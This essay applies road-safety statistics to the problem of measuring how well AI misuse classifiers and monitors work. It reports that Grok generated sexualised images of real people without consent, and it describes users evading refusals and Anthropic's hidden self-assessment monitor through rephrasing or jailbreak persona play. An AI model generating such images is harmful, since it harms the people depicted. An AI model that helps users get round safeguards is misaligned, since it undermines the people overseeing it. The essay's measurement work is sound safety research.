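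Total traffic is the easiest candidate to count and the one a classifier affects least, because misusers are so small a share of users that the total would hardly change if they all left. But it fails the second requirement badly, as data on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, show. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok from February and March 2026. In about 1,500 of them, Grok produced a sexualised image of a real person without that person's consent. That is 3% of the roughly 50,000 conversations in which Grok generated an image, but only 0.07% of all conversations. If people started asking Grok twice as many factual questions, the second rate would nearly halve with no change in abuse. Image conversations are a better denominator because this abuse could have happened in any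 of them, but their number also rises when more people make harmless pictures.

### One example, broken twice

Violations in a domain the safeguard doesn't cover come closest to working as control events. Imagine 1,000 misusers on a model without the biology classifier and 500 on the same model with it. Each sends one harmful biology request and later two requests that break other rules, mostly about fraud. The classifier blocks 80% of the biology requests it screens, and the model answers all the others. The ratio of relevant to control events is then 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5 without the classifier and 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 with it. The odds ratio is 0.2, so the estimated effectiveness is 80%, which matches the share the classifier blocks. Comparing 100 with 1,000 would have given 90%, because it ignores the difference in the number of misusers.

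If half of the 400 blocked people leave immediately, their later violations disappear from the data. The control count in the equipped group drops from 1,000 to 600 and the estimate falls to 67%, although the classifier still prevented 80% of the harmful answers on this system. Some of those people will get help elsewhere, but that is displacement, a separate problem. If a classifier blocks a share b of misusers and a share q of those blocked leave, the odds ratio is (1 − b) ÷ (1 − bq). When everyone who is blocked leaves, q and the odds ratio are both 1, and a classifier that stops 80% of requests appears to have no effect.

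The estimate can also be too high. Suppose nobody leaves, but 200 of the blocked people rephrase. Each sends two more versions of the request, disguised as fiction or role-play, and the labellers file these under other violations. This raises the control count to 1,400 and the estimate to 86%. If 100 of the disguised requests succeed, 200 people in the equipped group have obtained help instead of 100, and the true effectiveness is only 60%.

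| | Without classifier | With classifier, no reaction | Half of blocked users leave | Half of blocked users rephrase | Half leave, half rephrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful biology answers found by labellers | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Other violations | 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Estimated effectiveness | | 80% | 67% | 86% | 80% |
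| True effectiveness on this system | | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

In the last column, the two reactions cancel out in the control count, so both groups have two other violations per person, as they should. The estimate is still wrong by 20 points.

A partial fix is to count only what people did before they were first blocked, since the classifier cannot have changed that behavior unless they already knew about it. But the estimate would then apply only to first attempts and would miss everyone who succeeded by rephrasing.

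### Evidence that users leave and rephrase

Both reactions occur in real logs. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied public records of conversations with 15 models between 2023 and 2025. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompt because people who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner anyway. For one model, the adjustment reduced the gap from 21 percentage points to 3.

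Thirteen combinations of model and data source had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who carried on by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. Of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal, 58% retried or rephrased the request, and another 20% escalated with jailbreak tactics such as persona play or threats. After an answer, 6.5% of messages used such tactics. Among GPT-3.5-turbo users in one sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model respond again, and the model often produced what it had just refused.

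These are refusals by the model, not blocks by a classifier, and someone who abandons a conversation may open another. The threshold for a risky prompt was also low, so many of these users were probably not trying to do harm. The balance between leaving and persisting varied with the users. After a refusal, GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in a general sample of one site's traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts. A developer therefore could not take a correction factor from another company's logs.

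### Negative-control outcomes

Epidemiologists call the general version of a control event a negative-control outcome. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the treatment must have no causal effect on this outcome, and the outcome must share the sources of bias that affect the result under study. For example, people who get flu vaccines may be healthier or more careful than people who don't. If they also have fewer cataracts, which a flu vaccine should not prevent, the groups probably differ in something besides the vaccine. *Spotlight influenza* (Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen, 2021) used negative-control outcomes to check for remaining confounding among Finns aged 65 to 100 over eight flu seasons. Economists and political scientists run similar checks, called placebo tests, as *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential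 Outcomes Framework* explains.

Medical researchers also have trouble finding outcomes that a treatment does not affect. Flu vaccines may prevent some injuries, because evidence suggests that older people hospitalised with flu are more likely to go to hospital later with an injury. *Relative Effectiveness of the MF59®‐Adjuvanted Influenza Vaccine*, a study of 4.3 million vaccinated people, therefore added cataracts, haemorrhoids, nail disorders and several other conditions as controls.

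Dividing by a control event, as crash researchers do, corrects an estimate only if the bias affects both kinds of event equally. Detecting bias requires only a control that the same bias would noticeably change. Suppose a developer adjusts for account age and country and finds 80% less completed biology misuse per account with the classifier. The same analysis finds 30% less fraud. The classifier does not check for fraud, so either the groups differ in some unrecorded way or blocked users are leaving. The fraud result alone cannot show which explanation is right. If the groups differ, and the difference reduces biology attempts by the same 30%, the right figure is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 71%. If blocked users are leaving, the right figure for this system is still 80%.

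A clean result is harder to interpret, because a negative control may show no effect even when bias exists. Bots and colleagues give three possible reasons: too little data, two biases that cancel, or a control that shares only some of the biases. The last column of the table above shows biases cancelling. A disturbed control does not prove that the main estimate is confounded either, since the disturbance may come from measurement errors or other biases particular to the control (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, *Negative controls*, 2023). Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, only 4.3% of which explained why the control should share the biases of the main outcome.

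Using many controls is probably the most promising version for AI developers, because their usage policies prohibit many different things. Drug-safety researchers have run the same analysis on dozens of drugs known not to cause the outcome, 37 in one case and 67 in another, and used the spread of the false "effects" to judge how large an estimate must be to suggest a real one. A developer could do the same with every kind of violation that the classifier does not cover. If the classifier appeared to change these by anything from −20% to +25%, an estimated effect of 15% on biology would be weak evidence of a real effect, while 80% would be well outside the range. This method is more likely to miss modest real effects. It also assumes that the uncovered categories share the range of biases that affect biology, which nobody can verify.

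Negative controls are poor at detecting errors that push an estimate towards zero, such as mislabelled transcripts. For these errors, Bots and colleagues suggest positive controls, which are cases with a known effect. A developer could have its own testers send a known number of harmful requests and check whether the labelling finds the same number.

Researchers already use controls in tests of safety classifiers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) evaluates alarms that should go off when the text reaching a classifier changes. Each test paired a stream of text that changed with one that did not. The alarm caught the change in 91.5% of 800 tests, but it went off on the unchanged stream in 5.6%. In 86.8% of tests, it caught the change and stayed silent on the unchanged stream. This setting is simpler than deployment because the experimenters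 know that nothing changed in the control stream.

### Turning AI incidents into rates

Outsiders have no request logs and work mostly with incidents that reach the press. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that raw counts of these incidents depend on the harm per use, the amount of use and the likelihood that somebody reports the incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attempts to separate these three factors for autonomous vehicles and deepfakes, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports.

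Abraham and colleagues first corrected for reporting delay, since recent months always look quieter than they were. They estimated from past incidents what share reaches the database within a given time, then scaled up the recent counts. If 60% of incidents usually arrive within a month, six reports for last month imply about ten incidents. For deepfakes since 2021, 97.7% arrived within four months, so they adjusted only the last four months, multiplying the latest count by up to five. They assumed that delays stay the same, and the correction cannot recover incidents that nobody reports.

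Autonomous vehicles have a good exposure measure, because California requires companies that test them to report the miles driven. These came to 23.4 million between December 2020 and November 2024. The database has 39 incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles, but this rate is flawed because the miles were all driven in California and the incidents were not all from there. Abraham and colleagues warn against a simple comparison with human drivers, who have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, because the database includes near-misses and software faults. They conclude that growth in driving, not rising risk, explains the number of incidents. The rate drifted downwards, but not statistically significantly (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no change in risk.

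The numerator is less reliable than the denominator. California also collects mandatory collision reports, and their monthly counts barely correlate with those in the incident database (r = 0.12). Abraham and colleagues used each source separately to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion", and the two agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. The incident database shows a small rise instead, because the suspension attracted news coverage. In the database, taking the cars off the road therefore looks slightly harmful, although it is about as effective as a safeguard can be.

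Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles. Abraham and colleagues use the stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where users can bookmark a project by giving it a star. They add up the stars of eight deepfake tools, halving the weight of a star every two years, and fit a regression:

log(expected incidents) = constant + time trend + β × search interest in "deepfake" + log(star index)

The model fits no coefficient for the star index and instead assumes that doubling the index doubles the expected incidents. The estimate of excess risk is what the regression leaves unexplained. This estimate jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data, and the result held when stars lost half their weight in 6 or 12 months instead of 24.

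Repository stars can show that incidents grew faster than the popularity of these tools from a certain date, but they cannot give a rate of harm per use. One star may represent a curious programmer and another a prolific fraudster, and many users never leave a star. People who make sexualised images with Grok do not need a code repository at all. From February to September 2025, incidents averaged 13.2 a month, the highest rate in the series, yet the adjusted risk was back near its historical average because the star index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether risk fell or the star index simply grew faster than incidents. On this measure, any safeguard introduced in early 2025 would appear to have worked, even if it had no effect.

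Better monitoring can make misuse appear to rise even when it hasn't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares AI usage with several series of incidents, notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. A single publication can also inflate a count. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from a few entries that summarise many cases at once, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Mengesha and colleagues grade estimates of harm and exposure by the quality of the evidence, from direct measurement down through proxies to expert judgement. Where the plausible values span more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate.

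## Recording: who notices the event and what they miss

Dividing relevant events by control events cancels exposure. It also cancels under-reporting if a crash is equally likely to be recorded whether or not the car has the feature. Safety features often break this condition because they change how severe a crash is as well as whether it happens.

American crash files contain crashes reported to the police. A death nearly always brings the police, so the census of fatal crashes is close to complete. After a minor crash, drivers often swap insurance details and leave without calling the police. When police come, an officer grades each person's injuries at the scene without a medical examination, usually on a five-step scale from no apparent injury to death.

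Suppose that automatic braking prevents 30% of rear-end crashes and makes the others milder, so that police hear about 45% of them instead of 60%. Of 1,000 crashes without the feature, 600 enter the records. With it, there are 700 crashes and 315 enter the records. The apparent effectiveness is 1 − 315/600, or about 48%. In general:

apparent effectiveness = 1 − (1 − true effectiveness) × (share recorded with the feature ÷ share recorded without it)

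If the feature prevented no crashes and only made them less severe, it would still appear to prevent 25%. Control crashes don't correct this error, because automatic braking doesn't make being hit from behind any less severe. Less severe crashes are a benefit, but the 48% measures neither the number of crashes prevented nor the harm avoided. The 49% that PARTS estimated for automatic braking could have the same error. A good feature can even look harmful if only one grade of injury is counted. If seat belts turn ten deaths into serious injuries and prevent five other serious injuries, the number of serious injuries rises by five.

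### Two people in the same car

Deaths are the best-recorded outcome, but a file of fatal crashes lacks most of the survivors. If a belted driver travelling alone hits a tree and lives, the crash never enters the file, so nobody can calculate deaths per belted driver from it. Files that include survivors can still give a biased estimate, because belted people used to have less severe crashes than unbelted people. Simple comparisons of their death rates led NHTSA to estimate in 1976 that belts prevent 60% of deaths. Adjusting for severity lowered the estimate to between 39% and 49%.

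Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, found a way to use the fatal file directly. In *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities* (1986), he looked at cars with at least two occupants and used one to measure how dangerous the crash was for the other, a method called double pair comparison. By varying the age, seat and belt use of the comparison occupant, he obtained 46 essentially independent estimates of how much belts reduce deaths. They averaged 41%, give or take 8 percentage points.

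Kahane (2000), in *Fatality Reduction by Safety Belts for Front-Seat Occupants*, applied the method to 30,665 cars from 1977 to 1985, each with a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died.

| Who wore a belt | Driver deaths | Passenger deaths | Driver deaths per passenger death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16,503 | 16,786 | 0.983 |
| Passenger only | 374 | 226 | 1.655 |
| Driver only | 288 | 589 | 0.489 |
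| Both | 739 | 895 | 0.826 |

When neither wore a belt, drivers and passengers died about equally often, with 0.983 driver deaths per passenger death. When only the driver wore one, the ratio was 0.489. The passenger is unbelted in both cases, so dividing the second ratio by the first cancels the passenger's risk and shows how much the belt reduces the driver's. The estimated reduction is 1 − 0.489/0.983, or 50.3%. Cars with belted passengers give a second estimate of 1 − 0.826/1.655, or 50.1%.

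The passenger's death serves as a control event. A violent crash raises the risk for both people, but the driver's belt has almost no effect on the passenger, although a crash can throw an unbelted driver against the passenger, which would make the estimate slightly too low. Using the driver's death as the control instead gives 40.6% and 40.8% for passengers' belts. Crashes involve about three drivers for every front passenger, so Kahane gave the driver result three times the weight of the passenger result and got 47.8% overall.

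### Belt laws and the sudden improvement in belts

New York's seat belt law, the first in the United States, took effect in December 1984. By August 1986, 21 states had one, including nine of the ten most populous. When analysts then added newer data, belts seemed to be getting much better at saving lives.

| | 1977–85 | 1986–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver deaths per passenger death, only the passenger belted | 1.655 | 2.425 |
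| Driver deaths per passenger death, only the driver belted | 0.489 | 0.377 |
| Effectiveness for drivers | 50.3% | 63.3% |
| Effectiveness for front passengers | 40.6% | 57.7% |
| Effectiveness overall | 47.8% | 61.9% |

The belts had hardly changed. But people who walked away from a crash could now avoid a fine by telling the police they had worn one, and the officer had usually arrived too late to see. People who died were often still in their seats, where the officer could check. The records of belt use therefore stayed roughly accurate for people who died but became inaccurate for survivors.

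Kahane gives an example with 100 unbelted people, 20 of whom die, and 100 belted people, 11 of whom die, so belts prevent 45% of deaths. If 15 of the unbelted survivors claim to have worn belts, the records will have 20 deaths among 85 unbelted people and 11 among 115 belted people, and the estimated effectiveness rises to 59%. The direction of the error depends on who is misrecorded. Kahane's *A Preliminary Comparison of Seat Belt Use Coded in Crash Databases* (2018) counts a quarter of the unbelted drivers as belted in a similar example where the true effectiveness is 50%. If the misrecorded drivers die at the same rate as the other unbelted drivers, the estimate falls to 40%. If they all survive, it rises to 67%.

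Double pair comparison does not correct for survivors who falsely claim to have worn a belt. When an unbelted driver dies and an unbelted passenger survives and claims to have worn one, the driver's death moves from the "neither" row to the "passenger only" row, which makes driving unbelted look deadlier next to a belted passenger. The method's internal check, which compares the estimates from two control groups, does not catch the error either. In the 1986–99 data, the two groups give estimates of 62% and 64% for drivers, which are close to each other but both far too high.

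The main evidence for misreporting is the timing of the increase. The yearly estimate rose from 46% in 1984 to 55% in 1985 and 61% in 1986, then showed no trend through 1999. Better belts would have raised it gradually, as new cars replaced old ones. The estimate also rose for cars of model years 1975 to 1979, from 48% in the earlier crash records to 63% in the later ones, although these were the same cars with the same belts.

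Kahane corrected for the error by assuming that the earlier result was right. The share of deaths that belts fail to prevent was 100 − 47.81 = 52.19% before the laws and appeared to be 100 − 61.89 = 38.11% after them. The ratio of the two is 1.369, which Kahane named the universal exaggeration factor. For any estimate from the later data:

corrected effectiveness = 100 − 1.369 × (100 − observed effectiveness)

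The correction lowers an observed 70% to 59%. Kahane then redid the analysis separately for eight types of crash and weighted the results to match all front-seat deaths, including those of drivers travelling alone. The corrected result was 45.0%, the same as NHTSA's official figure since 1984.

A single factor is less obviously right for every kind of crash and driver. It was reassuringly similar for drivers who had been drinking or otherwise behaving badly (1.36) and for the rest (1.38). Across 20 states it varied only slightly more than across random slices of the data of similar size. But the state comparison was unlikely to reveal real differences, because the early data for single states were so sparse that in Indiana belts appeared to increase deaths by 60%. Leaving 1985, when a few states already had laws, out of the baseline raises the factor to 1.452 and corrects the observed 70%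 to 56%. Kahane admits that the method has an element of "assuming what we are trying to prove", so he also checked the results against roadside surveys of belt use.

### Recorders in the car

Event data recorders provided a better check. These devices store what a car was doing around the time of a crash, including whether the driver's belt was buckled. In 1994, General Motors began fitting recorders that log belt use, and by model year 2016 nearly all new American cars had them. From 2002, federal crash investigators asked owners for permission to download the data.

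In 2002, recorders showed that 60% of drivers in the sampled crashes wore belts, while police reports on the same group of cars showed 94%. Roadside observers that year saw 76% of drivers wearing belts. Some early recorders defaulted to "unbelted" if the crash cut their power, and recorders count a belt buckled behind the driver's back as worn, but these errors are too uncommon to explain a 34-point difference.

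The most useful part of Kahane's analysis classifies each of 3,630 drivers from 2002 to 2008 twice, once by the investigator's judgement and once by the recorder.

| | Recorder: unbelted | Recorder: belted |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator: unbelted | 648 | 55 |
| Investigator: belted | 613 | 2,314 |

Taking the recorder as correct, the investigators wrongly recorded 58% of unbelted drivers with little or no injury as belted, compared with 29% of those with moderate or worse injuries. The investigators inspect the car and interview people, but they still made the same lopsided error as the police, though less often. Belts appeared to prevent 63% of moderate or worse injuries based on the investigators' records and 57% based on the recorders.

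After training in 2010, the investigators began to rely on the recorders, and disagreements between the two fell from about 20% of cases to 1% or 2%. In cars with downloaded recorders, the apparent effect of belts on injuries dropped from 63% in 2002–08 to 32% in 2009–15. In cars without downloads, where the investigators worked as before, it was 74% in the first period and 76% in the second. Kahane takes this as confirmation that better records lower the estimate. They probably do, but the difference between the two methods on the same crashes accounts for only 6 of the 31 points. The rest must come from something else, such as chance or a different mix of crashes, since these injury rates are not adjusted for severity. Someone who compared the two periods without knowing about the training could have concluded that seat belts had become about half as effective.

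NHTSA still uses the factor of 1.369 because only 411 of the recorder cases could be matched to the census of fatal crashes, and Kahane estimates that calculating a new factor would take about ten times as many matches.

### Classifiers that block and count

An AI developer knows exactly which accounts had a classifier running but has inaccurate records of the outcome, whereas the belt records were wrong about who had the feature.

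Counts of misuse are unreliable when the same classifier both blocks misuse and counts it. If a developer replaces a classifier that recognises half of misuse attempts with one that recognises three quarters, the count rises by half even if users behave the same way. If the developer switches the classifier off, the count may disappear. The Next Web reported that this happened at Anthropic, where a setting that stopped bioweapon classifiers from blocking contractors' chats also stopped the logging. An estimate of effectiveness based only on the classifier's own records would always be 100%, because the misuse that gets through is the misuse the classifier failed to recognise.

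Counting misuse with a second classifier is only a partial fix, because the two classifiers are likely to miss the same things. Suppose there are 100 misuse attempts, of which the blocking classifier stops 60 and the model answers the other 40. The counting classifier recognises 78 of the 100, including all 60 that the first one stops. It would count 78 completed misuses without the safeguard and 18 with it, for an apparent effectiveness of 77%. The true figure is 60%. If the two classifiers' misses were unrelated, the second would recognise 78% of the 40 completed misuses, or about 31, and the estimate would be right.

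Double pair comparison applies fairly naturally to chatbots. Some websites send one prompt to two chatbots and show the answers side by side. The prompt corresponds to the crash, and the two models to the people in the car. Both models get the same prompt, which removes differences in user intent. But the comparison covers only single attempts, and people planning an attack have little reason to use such a site. Someone also has to judge both answers by the same standard, and the belt data show how badly the method performs when the records favour one side.

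### Incidents in the news

In the public incident databases, journalists fill the role of the police officer but have no duty to attend events. Mengesha and colleagues say that the databases capture only a fraction of the harm AI causes, overrepresenting sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresenting slow or diffuse ones.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents from two such databases and warn that these probably do not represent the scope or frequency of real harms. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so they do not record harm that builds up over months. When a report did not establish whether anyone had suffered harm, the researchers graded severity by the worst case they could imagine, as they did for a chatbot that persuaded its user to have a dog put down. This is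 a reasonable way to map the kinds of harm AI can do, but it would be a poor basis for counting them.

Underreporting would bias a before-and-after comparison very little if its rate stayed constant, but press attention can change with the safeguard, as it did when Cruise suspended its robotaxis. If the announcement of a safeguard makes journalists curious, and the share of misuse cases they report rises from 2% before the launch to 3% afterwards, the safeguard will appear to have no effect even if it prevents a third of misuse.

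Official reporting does not yet fill the gap. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union and California had mandatory reporting schemes, with New York's due to start in 2027. The California and New York rules cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of the largest developers, and they do not require public disclosure. Most misuse would fall outside all three schemes, so the companies' own logs remain the best source.

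### Self-assessment at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic described a new way of counting misuse in its logs, in which its model Claude judges each conversation immediately after responding (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). Following a hidden instruction, Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 puts the increase at under 2% (*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*, 2026).

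On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Users never see the assessment. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic tried using it to block attacks in real time, but it worked poorly because attackers could tell what had triggered it and rephrase. Keeping it hidden also helps measurement, because users don't change their behaviour in response to being flagged.

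However, the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. Suppose 100 conversations are truly harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them along with 40 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 78% of these 120. If it flags both kinds at the same rate, it has found 62 of the 100 harmful conversations. It may also find some of the 20 that the stronger classifier missed, but the comparison would count those as false positives. This could well happen, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had not identified.

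Training makes the agreement harder to interpret. 凤凰网 reports that Claude learned the task from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then from rewards that depended partly on matching that model's priority scores. A model trained this way will tend to copy the stronger model's oversights, and a reference classifier built on a related model will probably share them. However, when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category barely fell. Claude was evidently doing more than memorising labels, though the experiment cannot show how often the reference was wrong.

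Across four models of different sizes, detection at the same 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Anthropic presents this improvement as an advantage, and it does help catch misuse. But it also makes mitigations' effectiveness harder to estimate, because detection can change with each new model, and the number of flags could rise several times over after a release with no change in misuse.

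### Halving misuse without moving the count

Even an instrument that never changes can be nearly useless for tracking rare misuse. Suppose the 78% and 1% figures are accurate and 100 conversations in a million are harmful.

| Per million conversations | 100 harmful | 50 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 78 | 39 |
| Harmless and flagged | 9,999 | 10,000 |
| Total flags | 10,077 | 10,039 |

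Fewer than one flagged conversation in a hundred is harmful, so the number of flags mostly measures how often the instrument flags harmless conversations. A safeguard that halves misuse lowers the number of flags by 0.4%.

Drift in the false-positive rate is a bigger obstacle than chance. A large developer has enough conversations, about 50 million from each period, for a drop of 0.4% to begin to stand out from random variation. But if the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.004%, perhaps in exam season, the extra false alarms would hide the entire improvement.

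Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they have a standard correction. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test detects, here 0.78. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly passes, here 0.99. The apparent rate is the share of all conversations flagged:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

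Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 10,077 flags per million, the formula gives (0.010077 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.78 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.000077 ÷ 0.77, or 100 per million. The formula is correct, but its numerator is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers, and the developer knows the specificity only approximately. A slightly different assumed specificity would therefore give a very different estimate from the same 10,077 flags.

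| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated harmful conversations per million |
|---|---|
| 0.90% | 1,397 |
| 0.99% | 230 |
| 1.00% | 100 |
| 1.01% | −30 |
| 1.10% | −1,200 |

An error of a hundredth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate is enough to more than double the estimate or make it negative. To measure it that closely, people would have to check about 3.8 million harmless conversations. An error in sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 60% instead of 78% changes the estimate from 100 to 131, and the error cancels when the developer compares two periods using the same instrument.

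If the false-positive rate is unknown but constant, it cancels when the developer subtracts one period's flags from the other's. The fall of 38.5 flags, divided by 0.77, correctly gives 50 fewer harmful conversations per million. But effectiveness is a percentage, and without knowing how many harmful conversations there were to begin with, the developer can't tell whether 50 fewer is a drop of a half or a twentieth.

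The correction works well for common violations. If 5% of conversations broke a rule, 4.85% would be flagged, and wrongly assuming a false-positive rate of 1.1% would still give an estimate of 4.9%. Developers could use the correction for everyday rule-breaking, which worries them least, but not for biological weapons.

### Rescoring old logs and reading samples

If the classifier changes between two periods, one remedy is to run a single version over the stored conversations from both, much as Kahane scored the same crashes by investigator and by recorder. Suppose the old classifier flagged 500 conversations in spring and its replacement flagged 800 in autumn, with equal traffic. The company's dashboard shows a 60% rise. When the new classifier rescores the spring logs, it flags 1,000, so flags fell by 20% when the same classifier is used for both periods.

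Rescoring needs the raw conversations, and a company may have deleted them or promised not to analyse them. If it kept only the conversations the old classifier flagged, the rest cannot be rescored. Blocked conversations also end early, so the classifier has less text to judge than it has for conversations from before the safeguard. Using the same classifier throughout does not keep its false-positive rate constant, because that rate depends on what people ask about.

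Human review deals with false positives directly. In the example, reviewers who read all of the roughly 100,000 conversations flagged out of ten million would find about 780 harmful ones before the safeguard and 390 after it, a clear halving. Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations would take less time but give a rougher estimate. Reviewers could also start with the high-priority flags if those were the outcome of interest.

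To find harmful conversations that the instrument missed, the developer also needs to review a random sample of the unflagged ones. These contain 22 harmful conversations per million, or about one in 45,000. Suppose that reviewers read one in a thousand of the unflagged conversations from the ten million, or almost 9,900. Four times out of five they will find nothing harmful and estimate a total of 780, when the true number is 1,000. The fifth time they will usually find one, which counts as a thousand and raises the estimate to 1,780. Sampling more heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold, and weighting the results to correct for this, makes better use of reviewers' time if most of the missed ones scored close to it. For common abuse, a plain random sample is enough. At the 3% rate that Fontana and colleagues found among Grok's image conversations, a sample of a thousand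 would contain about 30 cases.

Knowing the outcome can bias what reviewers record. A reviewer who sees that the model refused may take the refusal as a sign that the request was harmful, and would then count more attempts in the period with the stronger safeguard, where refusals are more common. To count attempts, the developer should therefore show reviewers the requests without the answers, mix the two periods together and hide the dates.

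## Selection: who gets the safer version

Even perfect records of misuse would not show whether the same kinds of people were using each version of a system. Car researchers have the same problem, because manufacturers often sell a new safety feature as an option or put it on expensive models first, so the drivers who have it are the ones who wanted it or could afford it. If those drivers are more cautious and would have crashed less anyway, a simple comparison will make the feature look more effective than it is. This kind of confounding, which comes from how people end up with the feature, is called selection.

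Dividing by control crashes removes only part of the problem, because caution does more to prevent drivers from running off the road than to prevent other people from hitting them from behind. Suppose a feature does nothing and all drivers get hit from behind equally often. Cautious drivers have one relevant crash for every four control crashes, and other drivers have one for every control crash. If 80% of buyers and 40% of non-buyers are cautious, the ratios of relevant to control crashes are 0.40 and 0.70, and the useless feature appears to prevent 43% of relevant crashes. Selection can also make a feature look less effective than it is, for instance if people who drive on icy mountain roads are the most eager to buy it.

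Cicchino, in *Effects of a Bicyclist Detection System on Police-Reported Bicycle Crashes*, studied Subaru models from 2013 to 2020 that offered EyeSight, a package including automatic braking, as an option. These versions of EyeSight could detect a cyclist riding along the road but not one crossing it. After adjustment for the driver's age group and sex, the model, the state and the year, equipped cars had 29% fewer crashes with cyclists riding along the road (interval 4% to 47%) and 5% fewer with cyclists crossing it. If more careful drivers chose EyeSight, equipped cars should also have had fewer crashes with crossing cyclists. The 5% difference suggests that selection was weak, but its interval runs from 26% fewer crashes to 21% more, so selection could still account for most of the 29%.

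### Stability control and its early estimates

Electronic stability control (ESC) compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and brakes individual wheels when the car starts to skid. It should mainly prevent crashes in which a driver loses control and leaves the road, many of which end in a rollover. ESC reached the United States in 1997 on Mercedes-Benz and BMW cars, and US rules have required it on all new light vehicles since model year 2012.

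*Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (Dang, 2007) lists several of the first estimates of ESC's effect, which were large. Aga and Okada found 36% fewer single-vehicle crashes for three Toyota models in 2003. NHTSA's preliminary study a year later estimated a reduction of 35% for cars and 67% for sport utility vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated reductions of 41% for all single-vehicle crashes and 56% for fatal single-vehicle crashes, but only 7% for crashes of every kind, since most crashes do not involve a loss of control.

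The drivers in these early samples were not typical. Mercedes-Benz and BMW supplied 61% of the passenger cars in NHTSA's preliminary study, and luxury General Motors models made up another 23%. Comparing those cars with all others on the road would have mixed the effect of ESC with the effects of the driver's wealth and age and of a heavier, newer car.

### The same model, before and after

NHTSA dealt with selection by comparing each model with itself. Dang used only models that went from no electronic stability control (ESC) to ESC on every car. The 1997 Chevrolet Corvette, for example, had none, and every Corvette from 2001 to 2004 had it. Dang left out 1998 to 2000, when ESC was optional, because the vehicle identification number did not show which cars had it. Leaving out those years also removed the buyer's choice of ESC from the comparison, since anyone who bought a 2001 Corvette got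 it whether or not they cared about it.

Some differences remain under this design. A buyer might choose a model because ESC has become standard on it. The equipped cars are also newer, so Farmer's *Effects of electronic stability control on fatal crash risk* adjusted for vehicle age, and PARTS later had to correct for model year. Manufacturers may change other things at the same time. Toyota redesigned its 4Runner for 2003 and made it harder to tip over, so later 4Runners would have rolled over less often even without ESC. Dang excluded them on a peer reviewer's advice.

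Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, tightened the design. He used at most three model years on each side of the switch to ESC, for 59 car models and 54 light truck or van models. He excluded 19 truck models from the rollover analysis because they gained ESC and rollover curtains, a type of air bag, at the same time. By then ESC had also spread to cheaper cars and pickups, so the sample was more representative. The table gives both sets of estimates as percentage reductions in fatal crashes.

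| Type of fatal crash | Cars, 2007 | Cars, 2014 | Light trucks and vans, 2007 | Light trucks and vans, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollover as the first event | 70 | 60 | 88 | 74 |
| All single-vehicle crashes, except with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | 36 | 38 | 63 | 56 |
| Crash with another vehicle, ESC driver at fault | 19 | 16 | 34 | 16 |

Five of the six estimates fell. This could be because the early buyers were unusually safe drivers, or because small samples had made some of the earlier estimates too high by chance. Kahane called one 2011 estimate, 47% for cars hitting fixed objects, "implausibly high" and attributed it to a lack of data.

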